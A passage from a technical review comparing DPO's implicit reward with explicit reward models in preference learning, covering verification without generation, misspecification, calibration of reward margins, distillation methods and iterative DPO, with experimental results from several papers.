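Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can score correct answers above incorrect ones even if its language model can't generate the correct ones. They call a reward a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer to a prompt at least δ higher than every incorrect one.

To construct such a reward, they take any reference model, multiply the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect answer. But the total probability of answering correctly grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), so if the reference model rarely answers correctly, the new model may rarely do so too.

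How much this proves depends on the margin. The construction multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exactly exp(δ/β), and one can show that no verifier with margin δ gets by with less. Suppose the reference model answers correctly one time in a million and β = 0.1:

| Margin δ | Implied preference for a correct answer | Factor by which the odds rise | Chance of generating a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
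| 0.1 | 52% | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 73% | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 3.6 billion | 99.97% |

Any positive margin gives perfect reward accuracy, so the theorem shows that accurate judging doesn't require good generation. With a small margin and a reference model that rarely succeeds, V(s) stays close to zero until an answer is nearly finished. The last few tokens then account for almost all of the implicit reward, and the model needs no foresight for the early ones.

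However, a utility estimate needs the right margins between answers as well as accuracy. If judges prefer correct answers 90% of the time, an implicit reward with the right margin for every possible answer implies a model that almost always answers correctly. At β = 0.01, a margin of only 0.22 would imply the same. An implicit reward can still do well on a test without having the right margin for every possible answer, since a test contains very few of them.

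The theorem also shows only that such a reward exists, not that DPO would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but unless P = NP, no efficient method can find such a cycle in every network that has one.

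Each of the 1,000 training prompts described a network with 10 points. The preferred answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer listed the points in an order that didn't form one. Both rewards were trained from Pythia-1B and ranked every training pair correctly. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The researchers then sampled one answer from the DPO-trained model for every training and test prompt, and none was a valid route. Other network sizes, learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

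The model could have become somewhat better at finding routes and still produced no valid one in 1,200 attempts. Ten points can form 181,440 different cycles, of which only a few are valid in a typical network, so random guessing would probably also have produced none. The judging task may also have been easy. If the rejected answers were random orderings, about six of their ten steps would use connections that don't exist, and even a rough check would detect that. Still, the implicit reward was almost perfectly accurate even though the model never produced a valid route, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO must learn to generate correct answers before it can recognise them.

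Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between generation and verification may explain why language models trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF. Users need a DPO-trained model to write good answers, and 99.3% reward accuracy doesn't help them if the model can't do that. The theorem also doesn't establish how many preference pairs each reward needs. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is mainly about that number, and they expect the difference between the methods to disappear with unlimited data.

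### Rewards that a language model can't express

Even with unlimited data, a language model can't give every answer an arbitrary probability, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Some rewards are therefore out of reach of its implicit reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* uses the statistical term misspecification for this situation. It proves that DPO then settles on the implicit reward that minimises

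Σ n(x, y₁, y₂) · KL(P_true ‖ P_implicit)

The sum runs over the pairs of answers in the data, n is the number of times judges compared each pair, and the two P's are the true preference probability and the one that the implicit reward implies. If the model can express the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the values of n don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs best and fits the others worse as a result.

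In the earlier example, the three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the correct order is second, first, third. A positive value of θ, the model's only parameter, gives the order first, third, second, and a negative value gives second, third, first. No value of θ ranks all three pairs correctly, but an explicit reward model that can set each answer's score independently could.

Training DPO on unbalanced comparisons gives θ = 0.40. At this value, the implicit reward ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, and the average true reward of the model's answers falls from 1 to 0.90. RLHF with an accurate explicit reward would not have lowered this average. For large β, RLHF would move θ to about −1/(2β), however often judges compared each pair.

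The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training answer and fits the sum to the preference data. A penalty pushes these numbers towards values that would not change RLHF's best language model. In the example with large β, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the language model can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the added numbers supply. Training then reaches the same model as RLHF.

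AuxDPO therefore repairs the language model more than it repairs the implicit reward. The model in the example now gives the best answer the highest probability, but its implicit reward still ranks the first answer below the third. The added numbers can't help with new answers because they exist only for answers in the training set.

The paper compares DPO and AuxDPO after training on UltraFeedback. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which the researchers turned into pairs of right and wrong answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model:

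| Model | RewardBench 2: DPO | RewardBench 2: AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro: DPO | MMLU-Pro: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3% | +32.4% | +8.2% | +14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1% | +43.3% | +6.3% | +12.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% | +11.3% | +22.2% |

AuxDPO also improved the answers the largest model wrote. On MMLU-Pro, the model answered 39.3% of questions correctly after AuxDPO, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training.

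These gains are large, but they don't show that misspecification causes the gap between the two rewards. The accuracies in the table come from the trained model's own scores for the two answers, so they are closer to ranking accuracy than to reward accuracy. The comparison also includes no explicit reward model.

It's also unclear why AuxDPO works so well. When a model has many more parameters than there are training answers, the condition behind the penalty may hold exactly only if all the added numbers are zero. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the added numbers absorbing noisy labels.

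There is also evidence that misspecification played little part in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the language models could represent the preferences they were trained on. The rewards differed on new pairs. With billions of parameters and a few thousand pairs, many different implicit rewards fit the data, and the more pressing question is which one training produces.

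### How many comparisons does each reward need?

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives bounds on how far RLHF and DPO fall short of the best policy. It assumes that rewards are linear functions of fixed features and that the policies, meaning the language models in training, are log-linear. The comparison depends on the number of preference pairs, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the separate dimensions of the reward and policy classes. The dimensions matter because a simple reward may have few parameters to learn even when the policy has many.

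Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of limited data and misspecification in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They find that with exact optimisation, RLHF, DPO or DPO on newly sampled answers can each do best, depending on how the reward and policy classes are misspecified. Misspecification alone therefore doesn't favour explicit reward models. For example, when both classes can express the same rewards but neither contains the true one, DPO on new answers can beat both RLHF and standard DPO.

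In one constructed case, RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn a useful reward from limited data. The true reward in this case is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few of many features.

Suppose a reward is sparse, depending on only 5 of 10,000 features. The number of comparisons needed by a method designed for sparse rewards scales roughly with 5 × log(10,000), or about 46, instead of with 10,000, though the actual number also depends on constants and label noise. The token contributions in DPO's implicit reward need not be sparse, because V(s) can depend on anything that affects how the answer will continue. DPO may therefore lose this advantage even when the reward itself is sparse.

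Razin and colleagues object that the construction uses unusual forms of reward and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward. The construction proves that a large difference in data requirements is possible, but not that it occurs with ordinary reward models.

The UltraFeedback experiments are at least consistent with such a difference, since the explicit reward model's lead on held-out pairs was much larger after training on 2,000 pairs than after about 100,000. But the experiments also differed in models and settings.

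Other results don't follow this pattern. On reasoning, the explicit reward model seemed to need more data than the implicit one. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the win-rate gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as they added training data. They suggest that learning to generate good summaries would take many more pairs than they had, which would explain why the gap hadn't started to close.

### Does DPO need a larger model?

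A related argument concerns model size rather than the amount of data. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. It also attributes slow learning to large vocabularies, because DPO adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens and a large vocabulary contains many that seldom appear in training.

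Razin and colleagues' experiments limit how much of the accuracy gap capacity can explain. If the implicit reward had lacked capacity, its training loss should have been higher than the explicit reward's, but both fitted the training data about equally well. Capacity could still matter when training on hundreds of thousands of varied preference pairs, and Lin and colleagues tested too few model sizes to settle the question.

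The workshop study proposes removing the softmax, which turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. A token's log-probability is its raw score minus a normalising term that depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary. Without this term, raising the score of "Yes" doesn't automatically lower the reward of "Certainly". The study reports that removing the softmax makes the implicit reward more effective.

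For one-word answers to the same prompt, though, the normalising term already cancels out of the reward margin, so Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens would still apply. Any benefit must come from longer answers, where the terms differ once the two texts diverge. The change also means that the score is no longer the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, so DPO's derivation no longer guarantees that the language model is optimal for it.

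### Intermediate tokens and the reference model

The implicit reward also differs from an explicit one in two simpler ways, either of which could plausibly make it less accurate. It subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and it uses the hidden representations at every position in the answer, most of which reflect only part of the text. For example, if a sentence begins "This is correct" and continues "only if you ignore the second condition", the representation after the first three words can't reflect the qualification.

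Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback. They built an explicit reward model that averages the hidden representations from all positions in the answer before applying its linear layer. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference model, using log π(y | x) as the score.

Neither change altered the pattern. Both implicit rewards were less robust to rewording than both explicit ones, but did about as well or better on new subjects. Razin and colleagues add that intermediate representations could still do harm in tasks where the last token can reverse an answer's meaning.

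The reference model may account for part of the gap. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with summaries, training without it raised accuracy on held-out pairs, although the explicit reward model was still more accurate. Razin and colleagues' version without the reference model also drops the factor β, which was 0.01 in their other runs, so their test changes the scale of the reward too.

These results don't conflict with the large drops in accuracy that Lambert and colleagues saw when they scored released DPO models without their reference models. Those models were trained relative to a reference model, so removing it for scoring changed the quantity that training had fitted. Here the researchers trained the models without a reference model from the start.

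### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together, because they concern different limits on learning. They predict that the gap should shrink under different conditions:

| Explanation | Condition under which the gap should shrink |
|---|---|
| Dependence on wording | New answers use the same words as the training answers |
| Greater need for data | Training uses more preference pairs |
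| Misspecification | The model can express a reward closer to the true one |
| Greater need for capacity | The language model is larger |

Dependence on wording could also explain why the implicit reward needs more data. If it has to learn separately that "Yes" and "Certainly" are both good answers, it needs enough pairs to cover both. A larger dataset contains more ways of saying the same thing, so the disadvantage should shrink as the data grow. This would also help explain why the implicit reward did so much worse on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs after training on only 2,000 of them.

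Misspecification and limited capacity are overlapping explanations, since a larger model can usually express more rewards. Both are more plausible for large, varied datasets than for the small ones in Razin and colleagues' experiments, which the models could fit almost perfectly.

The argument about generation and verification is compatible with the other explanations if it means that token scores take more data to learn. Razin and colleagues refute a different version, which is that an implicit reward can't judge answers its model can't generate.

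The other explanations, like the one based on wording, don't predict that the implicit reward would be more accurate on code. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, DPO can do better under some kinds of misspecification, but the analysis compares the resulting language models and doesn't identify what is special about code.

One could separate the two best-supported explanations by training the implicit and explicit rewards on increasing amounts of data and testing them on original and paraphrased answers. If the implicit reward only needs more data, the accuracy gap should shrink on both kinds of answers. If it depends mainly on wording, the gap should remain larger on paraphrases whose words are still rare in the training set.

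## Are the implicit reward's margins calibrated?

Researchers have rarely measured the calibration of these margins directly. In the closest comparison, from 2026, implicit and explicit rewards were about equally well calibrated, but only after the researchers had chosen training settings partly for calibration. Theory and an experiment with random labels suggest that DPO tends to make margins too wide when each training pair has a single label and training continues for a long time.

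A reward is calibrated if its margins imply the right preference probabilities. Across all pairs where the margin implies an 80% preference for one answer, about 80% of judgements should favour that answer.

### How to measure calibration

The usual method sorts test pairs into bins by the probability that the reward implies for the answer it favours. It then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of pairs in which the judge agreed. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

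| Bin | Pairs | Average implied preference | Judge agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 80–100% | 300 | 92% | 77% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the pairs. Here it is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.064. This reward is overconfident, mostly on the pairs where its predicted probabilities are highest.

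Preference datasets mark one answer in every pair as preferred, so binning pairs by the probability implied for that answer makes the observed frequency 100% in every bin by construction. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. They note that this gives the same ECE as using the answer the model favours, as in the table.

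A low ECE doesn't make a reward useful. Before training, DPO's implicit reward is zero for every answer, which implies a 50% chance that either answer in a pair is preferred. Its ECE is zero, even though it doesn't rank any answer above another.

Log loss, which is the DPO loss calculated on held-out pairs, penalises both faults. Suppose 75% of judges prefer the first of two answers. A reward that implies 75% has an expected loss of 0.56, and one that implies 50% has an expected loss of 0.69. A reward that implies 99% ranks the answers correctly but has an expected loss of 1.16, because the loss is large whenever a judge prefers the second answer.

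Neither measure shows whether an individual pair's margin is right, since most pairs have only one label. To check individual margins, researchers can generate labels from a known reward function and compare the probabilities the margins imply with the true ones. But such labels usually follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while real judges' preferences don't.

"Calibration" has other meanings in this literature. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) studies whether a language model's confidence in its own output matches how often the output is correct. It points out that DPO fits preference probabilities rather than output probabilities, so one can be well calibrated when the other isn't.

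### One log-ratio at two values of β

The preference that a log-ratio implies depends on β. If the log-odds between two answers shift by 20 nats, the margin is 2 at β = 0.1, which implies an 88% preference. At β = 0.01, the same shift gives a margin of 0.2, which implies a 55% preference.

The appropriate β is the one used in training, because the loss fitted the labels on that scale. Scoring a released model with the wrong β, or with none, makes every margin too wide or too narrow by the same factor. Leaving β out can make a large difference. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which uses "calibration" to mean removing length bias, reports that the raw log-ratios of DPO models are usually large, so a simple length penalty had no effect on most of these models.

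With some labelled pairs, one can also choose a new multiplier after training that minimizes the log loss. This corrects a uniform scaling error without changing any ranking. But if the margins are too wide for chat and too narrow for code, no single multiplier can correct both. A multiplier chosen on familiar data may also be wrong for unfamiliar data.

### Why single labels widen the margins

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the ordinary DPO loss uses the direction of a preference but not its strength.

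*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on an argument from Azar and colleagues (2023). If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward margin, and the optimal language model gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever β is.

Judges are rarely unanimous, but when a pair has only one label, DPO's loss treats the preference as unanimous. Fisch and colleagues consider a case where no answer appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each answer. Training can then change each pair's margin m independently. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero, so only infinite margins minimise it. A larger β changes how quickly training widens the margins but doesn't stop them from growing without limit.

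If four votes split 3 to 1, the best margin is instead finite, at log 3, or 1.10. With one vote per pair, a model that memorises the labels can become far too confident. Suppose 75% of judges prefer the better answer in every pair, and the model becomes certain of whichever answer received the one vote. A new judge agrees with the model 75% of the time on the 75% of pairs where that vote went to the better answer, and 25% of the time on the rest. Overall, new judges agree with the model 62.5% of the time, although it is certain about every pair.

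Real models share parameters between answers, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the margins on those pairs. Shen and colleagues saw this effect in explicit reward models. When they flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, calibration improved (ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086) because the implied probabilities moved towards 50%. Ranking accuracy fell slightly, to 93–95% of its best level.

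A model that isn't flexible enough to fit every label will also have finite margins. The result in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* implies that these margins will fit best on the pairs that judges compared most often.

Training also pushes an explicit reward model's margins towards infinity, because on the same labels it minimises the same function of the margin as DPO. In the UltraFeedback experiments by Razin and colleagues, both rewards reached training losses equivalent to giving the preferred response a probability of roughly 96% or more. On new pairs, however, the explicit reward ranked only 75% correctly and the implicit reward only 65%. If the margins on the new pairs were anywhere near as wide as in training, both rewards were overconfident, and the implicit one more so.

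### The preferred answer's reward can fall

The loss also constrains only the difference between the two rewards, not their level. Suppose training in the blue sky example had lowered both log-probabilities, from −42 to −45 for the preferred answer and from −35 to −43 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards would be −0.3 and −0.8. The margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, but the preferred answer would be less likely than before training.

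Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It doesn't affect calibration on the training pair, whose margin is the same either way, but it makes comparisons with other answers less reliable. Probabilities add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, answers that no judge has seen must gain probability, and with it implicit reward.

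Fisch and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever every rejected answer has a probability of zero and every preferred answer has any probability above zero. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.3 each and a third, unseen answer 0.4. Training could end with probabilities of 0.001, 0 and 0.999, respectively, which fits the label perfectly. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward would be −0.57 for the preferred answer and +0.09 for the unseen one. This would imply that only 34% of judges prefer the preferred answer to the unseen one, which could be gibberish.

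They also study how gradient descent might reach this outcome, using a model that scores a text by its word counts and ignores word order. If the preferred sentence is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat", DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog", and leaves the other scores unchanged. As training continues, probability shifts towards "cat cat cat", because every word in it is the one whose score DPO raises.

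However, the preferred sentence's probability rises at first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely words and β = 0.1, it starts to fall only after the implied preference for that sentence reaches about 88%. In this example, stopping training before the margin becomes extreme would prevent the problem. Fisch and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the answers are similar, so a stopping point that suits very different answers may come too late for similar ones.

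### A test against known probabilities

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared explicit and implicit rewards with known preference probabilities. They trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, treated its scores as the truth, and used them to relabel the pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained both kinds of reward on about 4,700 prompts, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters).

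The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones on validation data. The evidence is a plot of the distributions of probabilities, without an average error or a log loss. Similar distributions are also weaker evidence than agreement on each pair, since a reward could imply a probability of 90% for the right number of pairs but for the wrong pairs.

A more serious concern is that the plot may use the wrong scale. The formula printed with this comparison omits β from the implicit probability, although a later formula in the same paper includes it and training used β = 0.05. If the plot also omits β, every implicit margin is 20 times too large. A shift of 20 nats, which should imply a 73% preference, would then appear as near certainty, and the plot would mostly show this scaling error. It is unclear which formula the plot uses.

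The training settings may also have differed. The main text describes the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but the appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64 for DPO, and 10⁻⁵ and 128 for the explicit model. With one pass over so few prompts, DPO would have made only about 70 small updates, which could leave its margins too narrow instead of too wide.

A second test doesn't depend on β. Zhang and colleagues sampled between 2 and 16 answers to each test prompt and used each reward to pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the explicit model ranks answers better, but only weak evidence that its margins are better calibrated.

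### Training on random labels

The same researchers also trained both rewards on HH-RLHF pairs they had labeled by coin flip. These labels contain no information, so a calibrated reward should imply a preference probability of about 50% for any new pair, which gives a loss of 0.69. The researchers trained both rewards from Pythia-1.4B, with three passes over the data and the same learning rate.

The explicit model's loss stayed close to 0.69, the level of guessing, on both the random training labels and the original validation labels. The implicit reward's training loss fell almost to zero, while its validation loss rose well above 0.69. It had become confident about new pairs without having learned anything about them. This happened at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

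Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by flexibility. In Pythia-1.4B, the final layer that produces the implicit reward has about 103 million parameters, and the explicit model's has about 2,000. They also prove a bound on the error of an estimated preference probability. If the true probabilities are among N candidate functions and training finds the best fit to n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between the estimated and true probabilities, is at most

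2 log(N/δ)/n

A more flexible reward has a larger N and so a looser upper bound on its error, but this doesn't prove that its error is larger. The two rewards also share a network of more than a billion parameters below the final layer. With that much capacity, an explicit model could presumably memorise random labels as well if trained for longer.

The implicit and explicit models may also learn at different speeds under the same learning rate. The implicit reward sums contributions from every token, so a small change in the parameters can shift its margin a lot. Still, the result shows that, under ordinary settings, the implicit reward can overfit noise long before an explicit model does. It is therefore important to monitor the loss on held-out pairs, because accuracy on the training pairs doesn't reveal this overfitting.

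### Direct measurements

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates for rewards, is the most direct comparison on ordinary preference data. It compares one DPO implicit reward with three kinds of explicit reward, all trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on RewardBench. The implicit reward is an average over several computations, each with random parts of the final hidden representation switched off (dropout). For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1.

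This is encouraging for the implicit reward, since RewardBench comes from a different source than the training data. But the researchers chose each method's settings subject to an ECE limit of 0.05 on UltraFeedback, and ordinary DPO doesn't include dropout or averaging, so the result shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than how a typical DPO model performs. The smaller models also implied probabilities close to 50% for most pairs, which makes a low ECE easier to get, and they were slightly overconfident on pairs where the probabilities were further from 50%.

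Other studies measure calibration only for explicit reward models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) plots calibration for explicit models trained to score summaries. It compares DPO's implicit reward with these models on accuracy, not calibration, and the implicit reward was less accurate across three model sizes and four random seeds.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how calibration changes out of distribution. They took an explicit reward model that scores English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

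| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the summaries lowered the model's accuracy by almost 7 points but hardly lowered its confidence. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 87% on the English summaries and 86% on the translated ones.

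When LeVine and colleagues instead inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the summaries, calibration got worse at first, then improved as they changed more words. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With many, confidence fell too, and the ECE dropped below its value on the original text. An explicit reward model may therefore be least trustworthy on answers that differ only slightly from its training data.

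There is no equivalent measurement for DPO's implicit reward under a token-level shift, but accuracy alone sets a minimum for the calibration error in some cases. A reward's implied preference for the answer it favours is always at least 50%. The implicit reward was about 2% accurate on the reworded Persona answers, so its ECE there must have been at least 0.48, whatever the value of β. The explicit model ranked all of those pairs correctly, so its ECE was at most 0.5 and may have been close to zero.

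### Learning margins from an explicit reward model

If single labels are poor targets for the margins, an explicit reward model can supply better ones. Fisch and colleagues first train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs. They then train the language model to reproduce its margins by minimising

(explicit margin − implicit margin)²

This is called distillation. If the explicit margin is 1.1 and the implicit margin has reached 3, the loss pulls the implicit margin back, whereas DPO would keep widening it. Fisch and colleagues prove that with enough variety in the pairs, distillation produces the language model that RLHF would ideally find for the same explicit reward. The pairs don't need labels, and the explicit reward model can be larger than the language model.

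They tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the judge, which tended to score long summaries higher. They selected training sets that varied the share of pairs in which the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. When that share was 50% or less, distillation produced better summaries than DPO, and an ensemble of five explicit reward models with different length biases generally did best.

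On a dataset of helpful conversations without an artificial bias, the gains nearly vanished. Models trained by distillation and by DPO each won 48.2% of their comparisons. The ensemble version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

Zhang and colleagues distil probabilities instead of rewards, in a method they call DP3O. The target for each pair is a mixture of its label and the explicit model's probability p:

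target probability of the preferred answer = α + (1 − α)p

With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO. If p is 70% and α is 0.5, the target is 85%, and the best margin is finite, at 1.73. Once the implicit probability exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and narrows the margin.

They compared this with other methods on Pythia 2.8B, using the known reward as the judge. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the reference model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset. In the last two columns, the researchers had also flipped some of the training labels:

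| Method | Training time | Win rate | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DPO with a fixed 70% target | 0.91 hours | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Distilled rewards | 1.54 hours | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 hours | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

A fixed target of 70% also keeps the margins finite, at log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for every pair, and was roughly right on average for these data. But it produced a worse language model than ordinary DPO did. The benefit of DP3O therefore seems to come from using a different target for each pair. Targets from an implicit reward gave worse results than targets from an explicit one.

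Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, although it scores almost 5 points lower on clean labels. DP3O takes 42% less time and is much more robust to noise. Iterative DPO uses an explicit reward model to assign hard labels, so when that model is poor, each round adds wrong labels that training treats as certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of iterative DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO to the explicit reward model, because replacing it with the implicit reward lowered the final win rate from 72.7% to 66.8%.

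The improvement was smaller on larger models. DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO in the earlier experiments by Meng and colleagues.

These results measure the quality of the language models' answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' margins. Distilled margins also inherit the explicit model's errors. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, with a language model as the true judge, the explicit model was 82.4% accurate but had an ECE of 0.24. By the usual definition of ECE, the model must have been underconfident about many pairs, because overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 0.176, even if the model were certain about every pair.

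### Setting the margins without a teacher

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as a more robust alternative to DPO, sets the same finite target for every pair's log-ratio difference. This prevents infinite margins but doesn't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

Fisch and colleagues found that IPO can separate two responses by less after a judge reports preferring one to the other. Suppose judges prefer a to b and b to c, and the target for each pair is 1. IPO then separates a from c by 2. If a judge also reports preferring a to c, the case for a should be stronger, but IPO reduces the separation to 1.33 because it now pulls that pair towards the target of 1 too.

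*Cal-DPO* (2024) adds squared-error terms to the preference loss that pull the implicit reward towards the true reward. Because these terms apply to each answer's reward and not only to the difference between the two, a suitable target can stop the preferred answer's reward from falling. But ordinary preference data don't contain the true reward, so the target has to be assumed. If it were ½ for every preferred answer and −½ for every rejected one, for example, every margin would be drawn towards 1 and every implied preference probability towards 73%, however strongly the judges preferred one answer to the other.

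## What happens when the implicit reward labels data, selects answers or guides training?

The implicit reward can improve language models in several of these roles, but in the most direct comparison an explicit reward model labelled data better. Labelling and selection require the reward to rank answers to the same prompt correctly. Filtering requires reward margins that are comparable across prompts, and reinforcement learning requires a reward that stays accurate as the model's answers change.

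### Labelling pairs for iterative DPO

Each round of iterative DPO has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward, and make the highest-scoring answer the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Lin and colleagues compared the two rewards in this loop in 2024. They trained both on UltraFeedback, starting from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, and then ran two rounds on prompts from a different collection. The rewards therefore had to judge unfamiliar prompts as well as answers from a changing model. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

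| Reward that supplies the labels | Before training | After plain DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit model's labels added 3.8 points to plain DPO's win rate, and the implicit reward's labels added 1.0. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the implicit reward's gain could be chance. The 2.7-point difference between the two rewards is less likely to be chance, although it comes from one small model. In Zhang and colleagues' later experiment with Pythia, the implicit reward also produced the weaker final model.

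### When the model labels its own answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much larger gains from the implicit reward alone in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their version of the loop, DICE, starts from a DPO-trained model, samples 16 answers to each prompt and ranks them by the implicit reward.

It is not obvious why this should help, since the reward contains nothing that the model didn't already learn from the original pairs. An idealised version makes the effect clearer. Let π₀ be the reference model and π₁ the model after the first round of DPO. Suppose the new labels follow the preference probabilities that the implicit reward implies, and the second round starts from π₁, uses it as the reference model and reaches its optimum. Then

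π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp(implicit reward(x, y)/β) = π₁(y | x)² / π₀(y | x)

At the optimum, a second round moves the log-odds between two answers as far again in the same direction, as it would with any refreshed reference model. Halving β would have the same effect. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and the loop trains on the model's own answers instead of those in the dataset. Chen, Liu and colleagues think using the model's own answers is one of the main sources of the gain. But the second round also repeats the first round's mistakes.

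Length is the clearest case. The answers that the implicit reward ranked first were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked last. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to length, and chose its size to bring the average difference close to zero. They also mixed the new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, on which both starting models had trained. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds were:

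| Method | Zephyr-7B-β | Llama-3-8B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 4.96% | 21.04% |
| Labels from prompting the model to grade its answers | 14.14% | 21.80% |
| DICE | 20.71% | 27.55% |

The length penalty accounts for most of Zephyr's gain. After one round on new pairs only, Zephyr scored 13.32% without the penalty and 18.88% with it. Doubling the penalty cut the score to 14.40%, because the answers became very short. If Lin and colleagues' loop did not correct for length, that could explain why the implicit reward produced so little gain there.

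Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared the labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time.

This appears to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the test favours the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from DICE's dataset, which pairs the answers with the highest and lowest length-adjusted implicit reward. The implicit reward therefore scored the two answers far apart in nearly every pair, while an explicit model might have scored many of them close together. A fair test would draw the pairs at random from the 16 answers. The explicit model also used its software's recommended settings, whereas the implicit reward came from a released model that its developers had already tuned.

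Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds and warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

### Choosing answers and filtering pairs

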